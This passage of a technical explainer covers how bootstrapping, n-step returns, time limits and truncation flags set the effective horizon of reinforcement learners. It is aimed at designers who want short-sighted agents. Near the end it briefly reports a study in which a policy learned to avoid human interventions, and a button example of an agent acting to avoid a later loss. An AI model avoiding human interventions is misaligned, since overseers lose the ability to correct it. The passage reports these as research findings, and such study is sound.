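The reduction misleads a designer who takes a good click rate as evidence of good long-term results, or the one-step form as evidence that the system has no long-term influence. The risk is greatest when the context includes a history that the system helped create, when actions affect which users return, or when the system retrains on its own logs. The reward also needs checking, as does any later choice between versions by average click rate, because this can favour versions with long-term effects even if each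 version is myopic.

A designer can test the bandit assumption by randomizing single recommendations and comparing the users' later contexts. If the contexts differ between the groups, the problem is not a true bandit. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it is one, because the effect of a single recommendation may be too small to detect. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Assigning users to different policies for several weeks makes accumulated effects easier to detect, but at Spotify even large, persistent changes to recommendations often had effects indistinguishable from normal variation in users' behaviour.

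## Bootstrapping and how it carries long-term value

A contextual bandit learns from one reward at a time and ignores everything that follows. Many reinforcement learning programs also use only one reward, or a few, in each update, but they add an estimate of the next state's value. This estimate can include rewards that arrive hundreds of steps later, even when the update uses a single recorded step, so the length of the recorded data is a poor guide to the learner's horizon.

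### From the final outcome to the next prediction

Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster could learn by waiting until Saturday and comparing every prediction with the weather. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) analysed a method that instead compares each day's prediction with the next day's. If the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, this method raises the predictions for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Arthur Samuel had used the idea in a checkers program in 1959.

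The two methods are closely related. If P₁, …, Pₘ are the successive predictions and z is the outcome, the error in the first prediction is

z − P₁ = (P₂ − P₁) + (P₃ − P₂) + … + (z − Pₘ),

because the intermediate terms cancel. A learner that corrects the first prediction by every later change makes the same total correction as one that waits for the outcome. In Sutton's family of methods, TD(λ), a change that comes k steps later has a weight of λᵏ. With λ = 1 all changes count fully. With λ = 0 only the next change counts, so the next prediction takes the place of the outcome.

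The same replacement works for returns. A Monte Carlo learner moves its estimate V(Sₜ) towards the observed return Gₜ by a fraction α of the difference, called the learning rate. Since Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, and V(Sₜ₊₁) estimates the average of Gₜ₊₁, the learner can use V(Sₜ₊₁) instead of waiting for the later rewards:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

This is the one-step temporal-difference (TD) update. Its target is Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁), and the expression in brackets is the TD error, δₜ.

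Sutton gives an example in which the estimate is more useful than the outcome. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one that the player knows loses 90% of the time, but the player happens to win this game. A learner that uses only outcomes rates the unfamiliar position as a win, while a TD learner gives it the low value of the position that followed, which draws on all its earlier games.

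### n-step and λ-returns

A learner can wait for several rewards before it uses an estimate. The n-step return is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ).

With n = 1 this is the one-step target. If the episode ends within n steps, no estimate is needed and the target is the Monte Carlo return. The λ-return averages all the n-step returns, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step:

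Gₜ^λ = (1−λ)[Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …]

In an episode that ends, the full observed return gets all the weight that remains.

γ sets how far the target reaches, while n and λ set how much of it the learner observes rather than estimates. If the value estimates are exact and the data come from the policy that the learner is evaluating, every choice of n and λ gives the same target on average. This follows from applying the Bellman equation n times.

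| Target | Observed rewards | Horizon once the estimates are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, n = 1 | 1 | Effective horizon of 100 steps |
| γ = 0.99, n = 20 | 20 | Effective horizon of 100 steps |
| γ = 0.5, n = 20 | 20 | Effective horizon of 2 steps |
| γ = 0.99, n = 20, no value estimate | 20 | Nothing beyond 20 steps |

### The running example, pass by pass

In the running example with γ = 0.99, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth about 1.92. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 1, so each update sets the estimate equal to its target. The table shows the estimated value of going right from s₀ after each pass through the right branch, from s₀ to the end.

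| Target | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, with value estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Three-step, with value estimate | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Three-step, no value estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first pass, the one-step learner learns only that s₄ is worth 2. On the second, it values s₃ at 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The value moves back one state per pass and reaches the decision in s₀ on the fifth. The three-step learner already values s₂, s₃ and s₄ correctly after one pass, because the reward of 2 lies within three steps of each. On the second pass, its target for going right in s₀ is 0.99³ × 1.98 ≈ 1.92. In general, with an n-step learner, a reward on the Kth transition takes K/n passes, rounded up, to reach the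 start.

Without a value estimate, the three-step return from s₀ is a sum of three zeros however long training lasts, so this learner goes left. Adding a value estimate to the end of the return makes the learner go right. Training on short data segments therefore does not shorten the horizon when the target ends in a value estimate.

They can delay learning, though, and the delay can be mistaken for a short horizon. A learner that has tried left values it at 1, so it goes right only when it explores. If it explores right in one episode out of ten, the one-step learner needs about 50 episodes to change its preference and the three-step learner about 20. A team that tested the one-step learner after 30 episodes would probably see it go left and might conclude that it ignores late rewards. Many programs store past experience and train on it repeatedly. With such a program, the one-step learner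 could get its five passes by replaying a single trip.

The λ-returns are misleading in a similar way. On the first pass all the estimates are zero, so the value of going right is 2(γλ)⁴, as if the discount factor were γλ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5 this is 0.12, almost the same as the value of going right when γ = 0.5. But the learner with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5 prefers right after three passes, while the value for the learner with γ = 0.5 does not change with more passes.

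### Generalized advantage estimation

Actor-critic methods often use the advantage of an action, q(s, a) − v(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Schulman and colleagues estimate it by adding up TD errors:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The generalized advantage estimate equals the λ-return minus V(Sₜ). With λ = 0 it is the single TD error δₜ, and with λ = 1 it is the observed discounted return minus V(Sₜ).

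The formula applies the factor γλ to TD errors, which already include estimates of future reward, so it need not discount later rewards by γλ. Suppose the policy goes left or right with equal probability, so that s₀ is worth about 1.46. If the value estimates are exact, going right gives a TD error of 0.99 × 1.941 − 1.461 ≈ 0.46. All later TD errors are zero because the reward of 2 arrives as predicted. The estimated advantage is therefore 0.46 for every λ, including λ = 0. If all the value estimates are zero instead, the only nonzero TD error on the right branch is the last one, and with λ = 0.5 the estimated advantage of going right is 0.12, compared with 1 for going left.

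Schulman and colleagues point out that γ < 1 biases the estimate relative to the undiscounted objective, however accurate the value function is, while λ < 1 adds bias only if the value function is inaccurate. In their experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ. Lowering λ makes the policy depend more on the critic, but does not shorten the horizon if the critic is accurate.

### Where short segments mislead

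Many programs collect a short stretch of experience, called a rollout, update the policy and then continue from the same place. If the program adds a value estimate at the end of each rollout, the effective horizon depends on γ rather than on the rollout's length. With γ = 0.999, it is 1,000 steps, even if each rollout has only 20.

Replay memories often store and sample single transitions, which can make the data look even shorter. In the running example, once the learner values s₁ accurately, the unrewarded transition from s₀ to s₁ is enough for it to learn to go right, even though the training batch doesn't contain the reward of 2.

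A critic trained earlier, or on other data, can also bring in value that the new data do not contain. The risk is greatest if the critic was trained with a larger γ. Suppose a critic is trained with γ = 0.99 and frozen, and a policy is then trained on one-step targets with γ = 0.6. The critic's value for s₁ is 1.941, so the target for going right is 0.6 × 1.941 ≈ 1.16 and the policy goes right. With γ = 0.6 throughout, the value of going right would be only 0.26. With the frozen critic, the policy goes right whenever the new γ is above about 0.515, instead of the usual 0.841.

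If the team keeps training the critic with γ = 0.6, the old values fade. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate for going right drops to 0.71 on the second pass and the learner switches to going left. But values fade only where the new data lead to updates, so a state that the new policy rarely visits can keep its old value for a long time.

### Targets that do limit the horizon

When γ = 0, the target is the next reward for any n and λ, because γ multiplies both the later rewards and the value estimate. Even a frozen critic with a long horizon therefore has no effect on the target.

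The other option is an n-step return with no value estimate. It ignores all rewards after the first n, whereas under a small γ a large enough late reward can still outweigh an early one. In the running example, a learner with n = 3 goes left even if the last reward on the right is 1,000 instead of 2. With n = 5, it includes that reward and goes right. Both options assume that the rewards contain no forecast of later events, unlike the podcast scores at Spotify.

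Removing the estimate from the end of each segment is not enough if λ is below 1, because the λ-return also includes shorter returns, each with its own estimate. Suppose a learner in the running example uses λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, looks three steps ahead from every state, and drops the estimate only from the three-step return. It learns that s₂ is worth 1.96, because the reward of 2 is within three steps of s₂. The one-step and two-step returns then carry that value back, and the estimate for going right settles at about 1.20, so the learner goes right. Setting λ = 1 as well prevents this by removing the shorter returns.

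Subtracting V(Sₜ) from the target, as advantage estimates do, does not extend the horizon, because V(Sₜ) is the same for every action in the state and so does not affect which action is better. A critic in the code therefore indicates a longer horizon only if the target includes its estimate of a later state's value.

A programmer can check this by changing the final reward in the running example from 2 to 1,000, training until the values settle, and looking at the estimate for going right from s₀. If the horizon is shorter than five steps, the estimate stays at exactly zero. If it rises at all, a value estimate is carrying the reward back.

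### How errors build up over many steps

Because bootstrapping bases each value estimate on the next one, small errors can accumulate until a learner with a high γ no longer responds reliably to distant rewards.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive the effect for a fixed path of H steps without discounting. Let Qₜ be the estimated value at step t, εₜ its difference from the true value, and eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁ the one-step error, where rₜ is the reward on that step. The true values satisfy the same equation with no error, so eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁. If the value at the end of the path is exact, adding these differences gives

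ε₀ = e₀ + e₁ + … + e_{H−1}.

The error at the start is therefore the sum of the one-step errors along the path. If these errors are unrelated and average zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error at the start of a path of H steps is √(H × L), where L is the mean squared one-step error that training is meant to reduce. With L = 0.01, the typical one-step error is 0.1, but the error at the start is about 1 for a path of 100 steps and 10 for 10,000 steps. If the errors all have the same sign, the sum after 100 steps is 10 instead of 1.

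An error of 1 can hide the benefit of a choice that gains 1 after 100 steps, even though γ = 1 gives that gain full weight. A lower γ limits the build-up of errors because it shrinks each one as it passes back through earlier steps. With unrelated errors of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the total levels off near 0.7 as the path gets longer. The problem is worst at the high values of γ that a designer would choose for a long horizon.

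Longer returns help because they contain fewer links between estimates, but they can add an error of their own. If the data come from a policy that sometimes acts badly, an n-step return includes the consequences of its bad actions, which the learner's own policy might avoid. For n-step returns, Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start by

(H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²Ā²,

where Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is negative if they are worse than the learner's own. With H = 100, L = 0.01 and Ā = −0.01, the error is 1 for n = 1, 0.87 for n = 2 and 0.95 for n = 10, so two steps are best. If the recorded actions are five times closer to the policy's own, with Ā = −0.002, the error falls all the way to about 0.22 at n = 100. The best n therefore depends on the quality of the data.

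### Experiments on horizon reduction

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether accumulated error limits learning in practice. They first used a "combination lock", a line of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, with γ = 1. On the longest lock, a value passes through about 4,096 estimates with one-step targets but only 64 with 64-step targets.

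One-step DQN's success fell faster than the 64-step version's as the lock grew. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and these value errors grew with distance from the end. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a learner has reached its nominal horizon. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

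Park and colleagues then trained on fixed datasets of up to a billion transitions from simulated robots. They compared an actor-critic method that stays close to the recorded actions with a version that used n-step returns. Both used γ = 0.999. The n-step version used n = 25 for puzzles in which a robot arm has to press buttons in the right combination, and n = 50 for the other tasks. The table shows how often each version succeeded.

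| Task | Transitions in the dataset | One-step | n-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 1 million | 17% | 0% |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 1 billion | 16% | 71% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 1 million | 9% | 0% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 1 billion | 16% | 36% |
| Humanoid robot in a maze | 10 million | 25% | 82% |
| Moving eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 0% |

On the smaller puzzle, a thousand times more data did not improve the one-step version, but it took the n-step version from complete failure to 71% success. With a million transitions, the n-step version did worse than the one-step version on both puzzles. This comparison may be unfair to the n-step version, because Park and colleagues tuned each method on the largest dataset.

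The name "horizon reduction" could mislead anyone who wants a short-sighted agent. The technique reduces the number of estimates between an action and its distant reward, from about 1,000 to 20 or 40 over the effective horizon of γ = 0.999, but does not change the objective. The trained agents became better at pursuing distant goals. If accumulated error is all that keeps an agent from acting on late rewards, raising n from 1 to 50 may be enough to remove that limit.

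The cube task shows that bootstrapping is not the only obstacle. The only methods that succeeded on it at all split the policy in two, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues argue that the best action for a distant goal can be hard to learn even when the values are perfect. Their method, SHARSA, combines n-step returns with such a split. With a billion transitions, it succeeded 96% of the time on the smaller puzzle, 71% on the larger one and 21% on the cubes.

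### Targets of varying length

Several methods from 2026 try to keep the benefit of long returns without the harm from bad recorded actions. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic assigns that action at least as high a value as the best of several alternatives. Otherwise the target stops there and uses a value estimate. On a combination-lock task, this method had the lowest value error across the lengths they tried, and it did better than fixed n-step returns on long robot tasks. Most of its targets covered only one or a few steps, so choosing which targets to extend mattered more than extending them far.

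*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) joins returns of varying length at intermediate goals and reports better results than fixed-length methods across 50 tasks. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) instead penalizes value estimates that conflict with inequalities over several recorded steps. Its results improved with segment length up to 64 steps, the longest tested, but the penalty adds some bias when outcomes are random. Another way to avoid bad recorded actions is to use a learned model of the environment to generate the extra steps with the learner's current policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes methods that do this.

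All of these methods try to make long-range values more accurate. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that shortening the data or the targets can change the problem and lose information that no algorithm can recover. In the running example, a learner that receives only the first three steps of each branch and has no value estimate cannot tell whether the right branch ends in a reward of 2, of 1,000 or of nothing. That would be a serious flaw in a system meant to reach distant goals, but it guarantees the limit for a designer who wants the learner to consider only three steps. Short segments combined with a value estimate do not give that guarantee.

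## Fixed horizons, time limits and truncated episodes

Ending every episode after a fixed number of steps limits the horizon only if the target for the last step excludes the estimated value of the next state. Otherwise, the learner still counts rewards beyond the cutoff, as it does at the end of any short segment.

The designer first has to decide whether the time limit is part of the task. A football match ends after 90 minutes, and a goal scored later doesn't count. A simulated walking robot has no such deadline, but engineers often stop its episodes after 1,000 steps to give it more varied experience.

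### The line of code that sets the horizon

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2018) gives the correct one-step target for each case. Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and h is the number of steps left, counting the current one.

| What happens on this step | Target if the limit is part of the task | Target if the limit is only for training |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself ends, for example because the robot falls | r | r |
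| Time runs out | r | r + γV(s′) |
| The episode goes on | r + γV(s′, h−1) | r + γV(s′) |

In the running example with γ = 0.99 and a limit of three steps, the choice of target has the same effect as it did for three-step returns. Going right from s₀ is worth 1.92 if the target includes a value estimate at the cutoff, so the agent goes right, but it is worth 0 without that estimate, so the agent goes left. The two versions differ by one line of code and have the same γ, rewards and episode length.

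### When the limit is part of the task

If a task really ends after a fixed number of steps, the best action in a given position can depend on how much time is left. The remaining time is then part of the state, and the agent needs it as an input. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with the Last Moment problem. An agent in state A can stay there for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. With a limit of three steps, jumping on the first step gives a total of −1, jumping on the second gives 0 and jumping on the third gives 1, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. Without the remaining time as an input, A looks the same to the agent on every step, so it can't learn this policy and the best it can do is never jump.

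If the time limit never changes, the elapsed time works just as well as the remaining time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) adds the time step to the critic's input, so that V(s, t) predicts rewards only for the remaining steps.

An agent that observes the remaining time often takes more risks near the end of an episode. In another of Pardo and colleagues' problems, a driver is stuck in a queue of cars and earns a reward only by reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with 50% probability. Overtaking moves it forward one slot with 80% probability but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left from the same slot, staying in the queue first and overtaking only if that fails reaches the exit 90% of the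 time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once.

Pardo and colleagues also tested PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks. The time-aware version learned better and more stably on several. With γ = 0.99, standard PPO often matched it at first and then levelled off, because better policies reach the time limit more often and so produce more conflicting targets. With γ = 1, standard PPO often diverged.

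One of the tasks was Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to dive forward just before the end, which gains some distance but would lead to a fall if the simulation continued. This is the correct policy for the objective, because a fall after the limit doesn't reduce the total reward. Other hard limits should lead to similar behaviour, since any harm after the cutoff is left out of the objective. The horizon also shrinks from 300 steps at the start of the episode to one at the end.

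### How values leak past the limit

An agent that doesn't know the remaining time may pursue rewards it can't reach before the limit, even if its learning target at the cutoff includes no estimate of future value. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid with two goals. Reaching the top-right cell gives a reward of 50, and reaching the bottom-left cell gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. Episodes start in a random cell and last at most three steps, and γ is 0.99.

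A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. In cells further away, about a third of the moves are the last of their episode and have a target of −1. The other two thirds have a target of −1 + γV(s′). A learner that can't tell these moves apart settles on their average:

V(s) = −1 + (2/3)γV(s′),

where s′ is the neighbouring cell with the highest value. The table applies this formula to the larger goal and compares the results with the correct values.

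| Steps from the 50 | Correct value with no limit | Correct value with three steps left | Learner without the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 43.1 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 41.7 | 0 | 3.6 |

The third column doesn't account for the smaller goal. If both goals are four steps away, the agent should stay put, because it can't reach either in time. The learner instead values the cell at 12, heads for the goal worth 50 and is penalised for three moves without arriving. No single episode covers all four steps, but the goal's value spreads back to the cell over several episodes. Episodes that start next to the goal raise the value of that cell, and other episodes pass through its neighbours with time to spare and spread the value one cell further.

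The leaked values are also wrong for a task without a time limit. In a cell six steps from the reward of 50 and two steps from the reward of 20, an agent with unlimited time should go for the 50, which is worth 41.7, compared with 17.8 for the 20. The learner estimates 3.6 for the 50 and 11.5 for the 20, so it goes for the 20.

In the running example, leakage can stop the learner from settling on a policy. Suppose the limit is three steps, γ is 0.99 and episodes start equally often in each of the five states. The learner uses one-step targets with no value estimate at the cutoff and doesn't know the remaining time. No episode that starts in s₀ can earn the reward of 2, so going left is correct.

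If the learner always goes right from s₀, a third of the moves from s₂ to s₃, and a third of those from s₃ to s₄, are the last in their episode. The estimate for going right is therefore 1.92 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.85, and the learner switches to left. But if it then goes right only one time in ten, far fewer episodes end between s₂ and s₃. The estimate rises to about 1.22, and the learner switches back to right.

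| Value estimate at the cutoff? | Remaining time as an input? | Estimated value of right from s₀, three steps left | Choice in s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0 | Left |
| No | No | 0.85 to 1.28, depending on how often the agent goes right | Keeps switching |
| Yes | No | 1.92 | Right |

Monte Carlo learners don't have this leakage, because they add up only the rewards from each episode. They still need the remaining time as an input in problems like Last Moment.

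### A separate value for each number of steps left

Keeping a separate value for each number of remaining steps prevents leakage. If the agent knows the environment's probabilities, it can calculate these values by backward induction, which starts from the final stage (*Tensor Low-rank Approximation of Finite-horizon Value Functions*, 2024). With no steps left, every state is worth zero. With one step left, an action is worth its immediate reward. With two steps left, it is worth its immediate reward plus the best one-step value of the next state, and so on. For the running example with γ = 1, this gives the following values.

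| Steps left | Left from s₀ | Right from s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent goes right only if it has at least five steps left. With four or fewer, it goes left no matter how large the last reward is. The same happens with an n-step return that has no value estimate.

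De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, learn the same kind of values from experience. For each horizon h from 1 to H, their temporal-difference update moves Vʰ(s) towards

r + γVʰ⁻¹(s′), with V⁰ = 0 in every state.

To choose actions, the learner stores action values and uses the highest value of Qʰ⁻¹ in the next state.

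This method also avoids a common cause of instability. In ordinary bootstrapping, an estimate helps to determine its own target, so errors can grow, especially when states share parameters and the data come from a different policy. With fixed horizons, each value function depends only on the one for the next shorter horizon, and the horizon-zero function, V⁰, is known exactly. De Asis and colleagues tested their method with H = 100 on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem designed to make ordinary temporal-difference learning diverge, and it converged consistently. Convergence does not require discounting, so γ = 1 is possible even in endless tasks. *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) likewise derives convergence from the step down to shorter horizons instead of from a discount factor. VP and Bhatnagar (2021)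 prove in *Finite Horizon Q-learning* that a version of Q-learning for finite-horizon problems is stable and converges.

The main drawback is that the learner has to update H value functions on every step. Sutton described the procedure in 1988 but, for this reason, did not test it. De Asis and colleagues point out that computers can do the updates in parallel. For a fixed policy, n-step returns reduce the work, because the learner needs only every nth horizon. With H = 100 and n = 10, this takes 19 operations per step instead of 100. This reduction is harder to achieve when the learner is also improving its policy, because each horizon can have a different best action and the learner has to compute all of them.

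De Asis and colleagues then compared fixed horizons with discounting in a maze where a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time. Each step gave a reward of −1, and even the best policy took about 62 steps on average. A horizon of 8 steps did badly, but 16 steps did better than 32 or 48. Discount factors chosen to match these horizons all performed about equally, perhaps because discounting always includes some of the noisy later rewards. A fixed horizon of 16 steps therefore behaves differently from a discount factor with an effective horizon of 16 steps. The agent with a 16-step horizon could also complete a task that usually takes much longer.

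On a simulated lunar landing task, a neural network that learned values for 64 horizons at once improved more steadily than DQN and was much less sensitive to γ. With γ = 1, DQN diverged immediately. The network's 64 outputs shared their hidden layers, so errors in the values for one horizon could still affect the others.

In these experiments the agent always acted on the values for the longest horizon, H, so at every step it looked H steps ahead, as in receding-horizon planning. To respect a fixed deadline, it has to use the values for the number of steps left. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that always looks three steps ahead keeps planning to jump on the third step and never jumps.

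The separate values can also show when a policy's rewards are expected to arrive. With γ = 1, subtracting the nine-step value from the ten-step value gives the expected reward on the tenth step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses fixed-horizon learning to explain policies.

### When the limit is only for training

When a time limit cuts off an episode of a task that has no deadline, the learner should add an estimate of the future rewards to the return. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The agent doesn't need to know the remaining time, because the limit doesn't affect what it should do.

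With this change, the agent on the two-goal grid learned to go for the 50 from everywhere, although each episode still lasted at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. An agent can keep hopping indefinitely if, at every moment, it avoids falling within the next hundred steps or so, so this result doesn't mean that the agent planned a million steps ahead. Limiting episode length in training may therefore not limit how long the behaviour continues.

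Pardo and colleagues then compared PPO with and without partial-episode bootstrapping, using training episodes of 300 steps for Hopper and a two-legged walker. The version with bootstrapping did much better in tests of up to a million steps. They also built a task in which the agent controls a ball, earns a reward of 1 for pushing a cube to a target, and then has to push it to a new target. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while tests lasted 1,000. The agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets.

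Bootstrapping from the cutoff works only if the agent has a reliable value estimate for the state where the episode is cut off. If every episode in the running example starts in s₀ and lasts three steps, the agent never goes beyond s₃ and can't learn that a reward of 2 lies ahead, so it goes left. Once some episodes start in s₂, it can learn about the reward and switch to going right. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states for this reason.

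Counting timeouts as real endings is especially harmful when the learner reuses old experience. How often the agent runs out of time in a given state depends on its policy, so old records become misleading as the policy improves. Zhang and Sutton found that a larger store of past experience made a learner much worse at finding its way through a grid. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result with a time limit of 200 steps. When they added bootstrapping at the timeouts, the agent learned faster and the size of the store hardly mattered.

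Studies of longer episodes disagree about how much the handling of timeouts matters. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested TD3, an actor-critic method that reuses old experience, on simulated robots with a limit of 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping at timeouts improved results significantly, especially for two robots that often reached the limit. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) found no effect in five environments with the same limit and concluded that long limits need no special handling.

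Episode length explains part of this. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and γ = 0.99, omitting the estimate removes more than a tenth of a state's value only in the last 229 steps, which make up about three quarters of a 300-step episode but less than a quarter of a 1,000-step one. Episode length doesn't explain why Reda and colleagues saw a benefit at 1,000 steps. The reason may be that their algorithm reuses old experience, while the methods in the other study learn mainly from recent data, but neither study tested this.

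Another remedy is to let episodes run past the limit and use the extra rewards only to complete the returns of earlier steps. The formula for the number of extra steps in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) is equivalent to the ε-horizon, so 459 extra steps are enough for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

Timeouts also distort evaluation. According to *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), counting a robot's timeouts as failures makes its policy look worse than it is, because some of those attempts would have succeeded with more time.

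### Terminated and truncated

Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, reports the two kinds of ending separately. "Terminated" means the task itself has ended, and "truncated" means something outside the task has stopped the episode. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classifies a deadline as termination if it is part of the task. Truncation includes artificial time limits and some other interruptions, such as a robot leaving its operating area.

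Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, originally returned a single flag, "done", for both. Many programmers used it to decide whether to add a value estimate:

`target = reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value`

This line removes the estimate at every ending, including artificial timeouts. The correct version for a task without a deadline is:

`target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * next_value`

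Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that the old library recorded timeouts in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. In July 2022, the developers checked the four highest-ranked tutorials in a Google search for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled timeouts correctly. They considered storing the extra information in a modified "done" flag, but old programs would then have kept running with the same error. Returning two flags instead forced programmers to revise their code.

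This correction can remove a horizon limit that a designer relied on. Gymnasium's TimeLimit wrapper, which ends episodes after a set number of steps, reports truncation, according to Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*. If a designer sets the limit to 50 steps to make an agent short-sighted, a correctly written learner will add a value estimate at step 50 and still count later rewards. An old program with the "done" error would have omitted that estimate, although values could still leak past the limit. Updating the program could therefore lengthen the agent's horizon even if γ and the time limit stay the same.

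Even with the right flag, the program may use the wrong next state. Many simulators reset as soon as an episode ends and return the first observation of the next one. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, modified their simulator to also return the last observation before the reset. They store this observation instead of its estimated value, because both the critic and the policy will have changed by the time the learner uses the record again. Their full method matched PPO on simulated legged robots, but they did not test this change separately. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for calculating returns, requires the correct next value as a separate input after a truncation, because the next value in memory belongs to a new episode.

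If a learner mistakenly adds the value of the new episode's first observation at the cutoff, its horizon can extend across episodes. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, that observation might show whether the agent pressed the button, so its value would reflect the coming loss of 10. The learner may then stop pressing the button to avoid a loss in the next episode, which the designer wanted it to ignore.

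Labelling an interruption as termination can also change what an agent learns. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a policy learned to avoid human interventions when they counted as terminations, even though the fine-tuning reward was always zero.

### Checklist for a hard limit

- Make the deadline part of the task. In Gymnasium, the environment itself should return "terminated" at the last step, because the TimeLimit wrapper returns "truncated".
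- Give the remaining time to both the policy and the critic. The elapsed time is enough only if every episode has the same limit.
- Use V(s′, h−1) in the targets and set the value to exactly zero when no steps are left. A network's estimate for zero steps may not be zero, so the program should set it directly.
- Start with a new critic. One trained without the limit, or with a longer one, already contains the value of later rewards.
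- Check what the program does at a reset. No reward or value from the next episode should enter a target from the current one.
- Decide whether the limit is a deadline or a moving window. A 50-step deadline leaves 10 steps after the agent has taken 40, while a 50-step window always covers the next 50.
- Examine the last few steps of episodes separately. If the agent could cause harm that appears only after the deadline, add a cost that it incurs before the deadline, but keep in mind that such a cost brings a longer-term concern back into the objective.
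- Test for leakage by repeating the earlier check with a last reward of 1,000, this time with a limit of four steps and with some episodes starting in s₁ to s₄ so that the learner encounters the reward. The estimate for going right from s₀ should settle at zero. If every episode starts in s₀, the test proves nothing, because the learner never sees the reward.

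## Planning a limited number of steps ahead

A planner uses a model of the environment to predict the results of each action, and the designer can choose how many steps ahead it plans. As with short episodes, capping the number of steps limits the horizon only if the planner assigns no value to the state where a plan ends. Even then, a planner that keeps replanning can do things that were not in any of its plans.

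### Receding-horizon planning

Control engineers call this method model predictive control, or MPC. According to de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, it goes back to work on industrial processes in the late 1970s. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It measures the current state.
2. It searches for the sequence of N actions with the highest total predicted reward, including a terminal value for the last state if the designer has supplied one.
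3. It takes the first action of that sequence and discards the rest.
4. It measures the new state and plans N steps from there.

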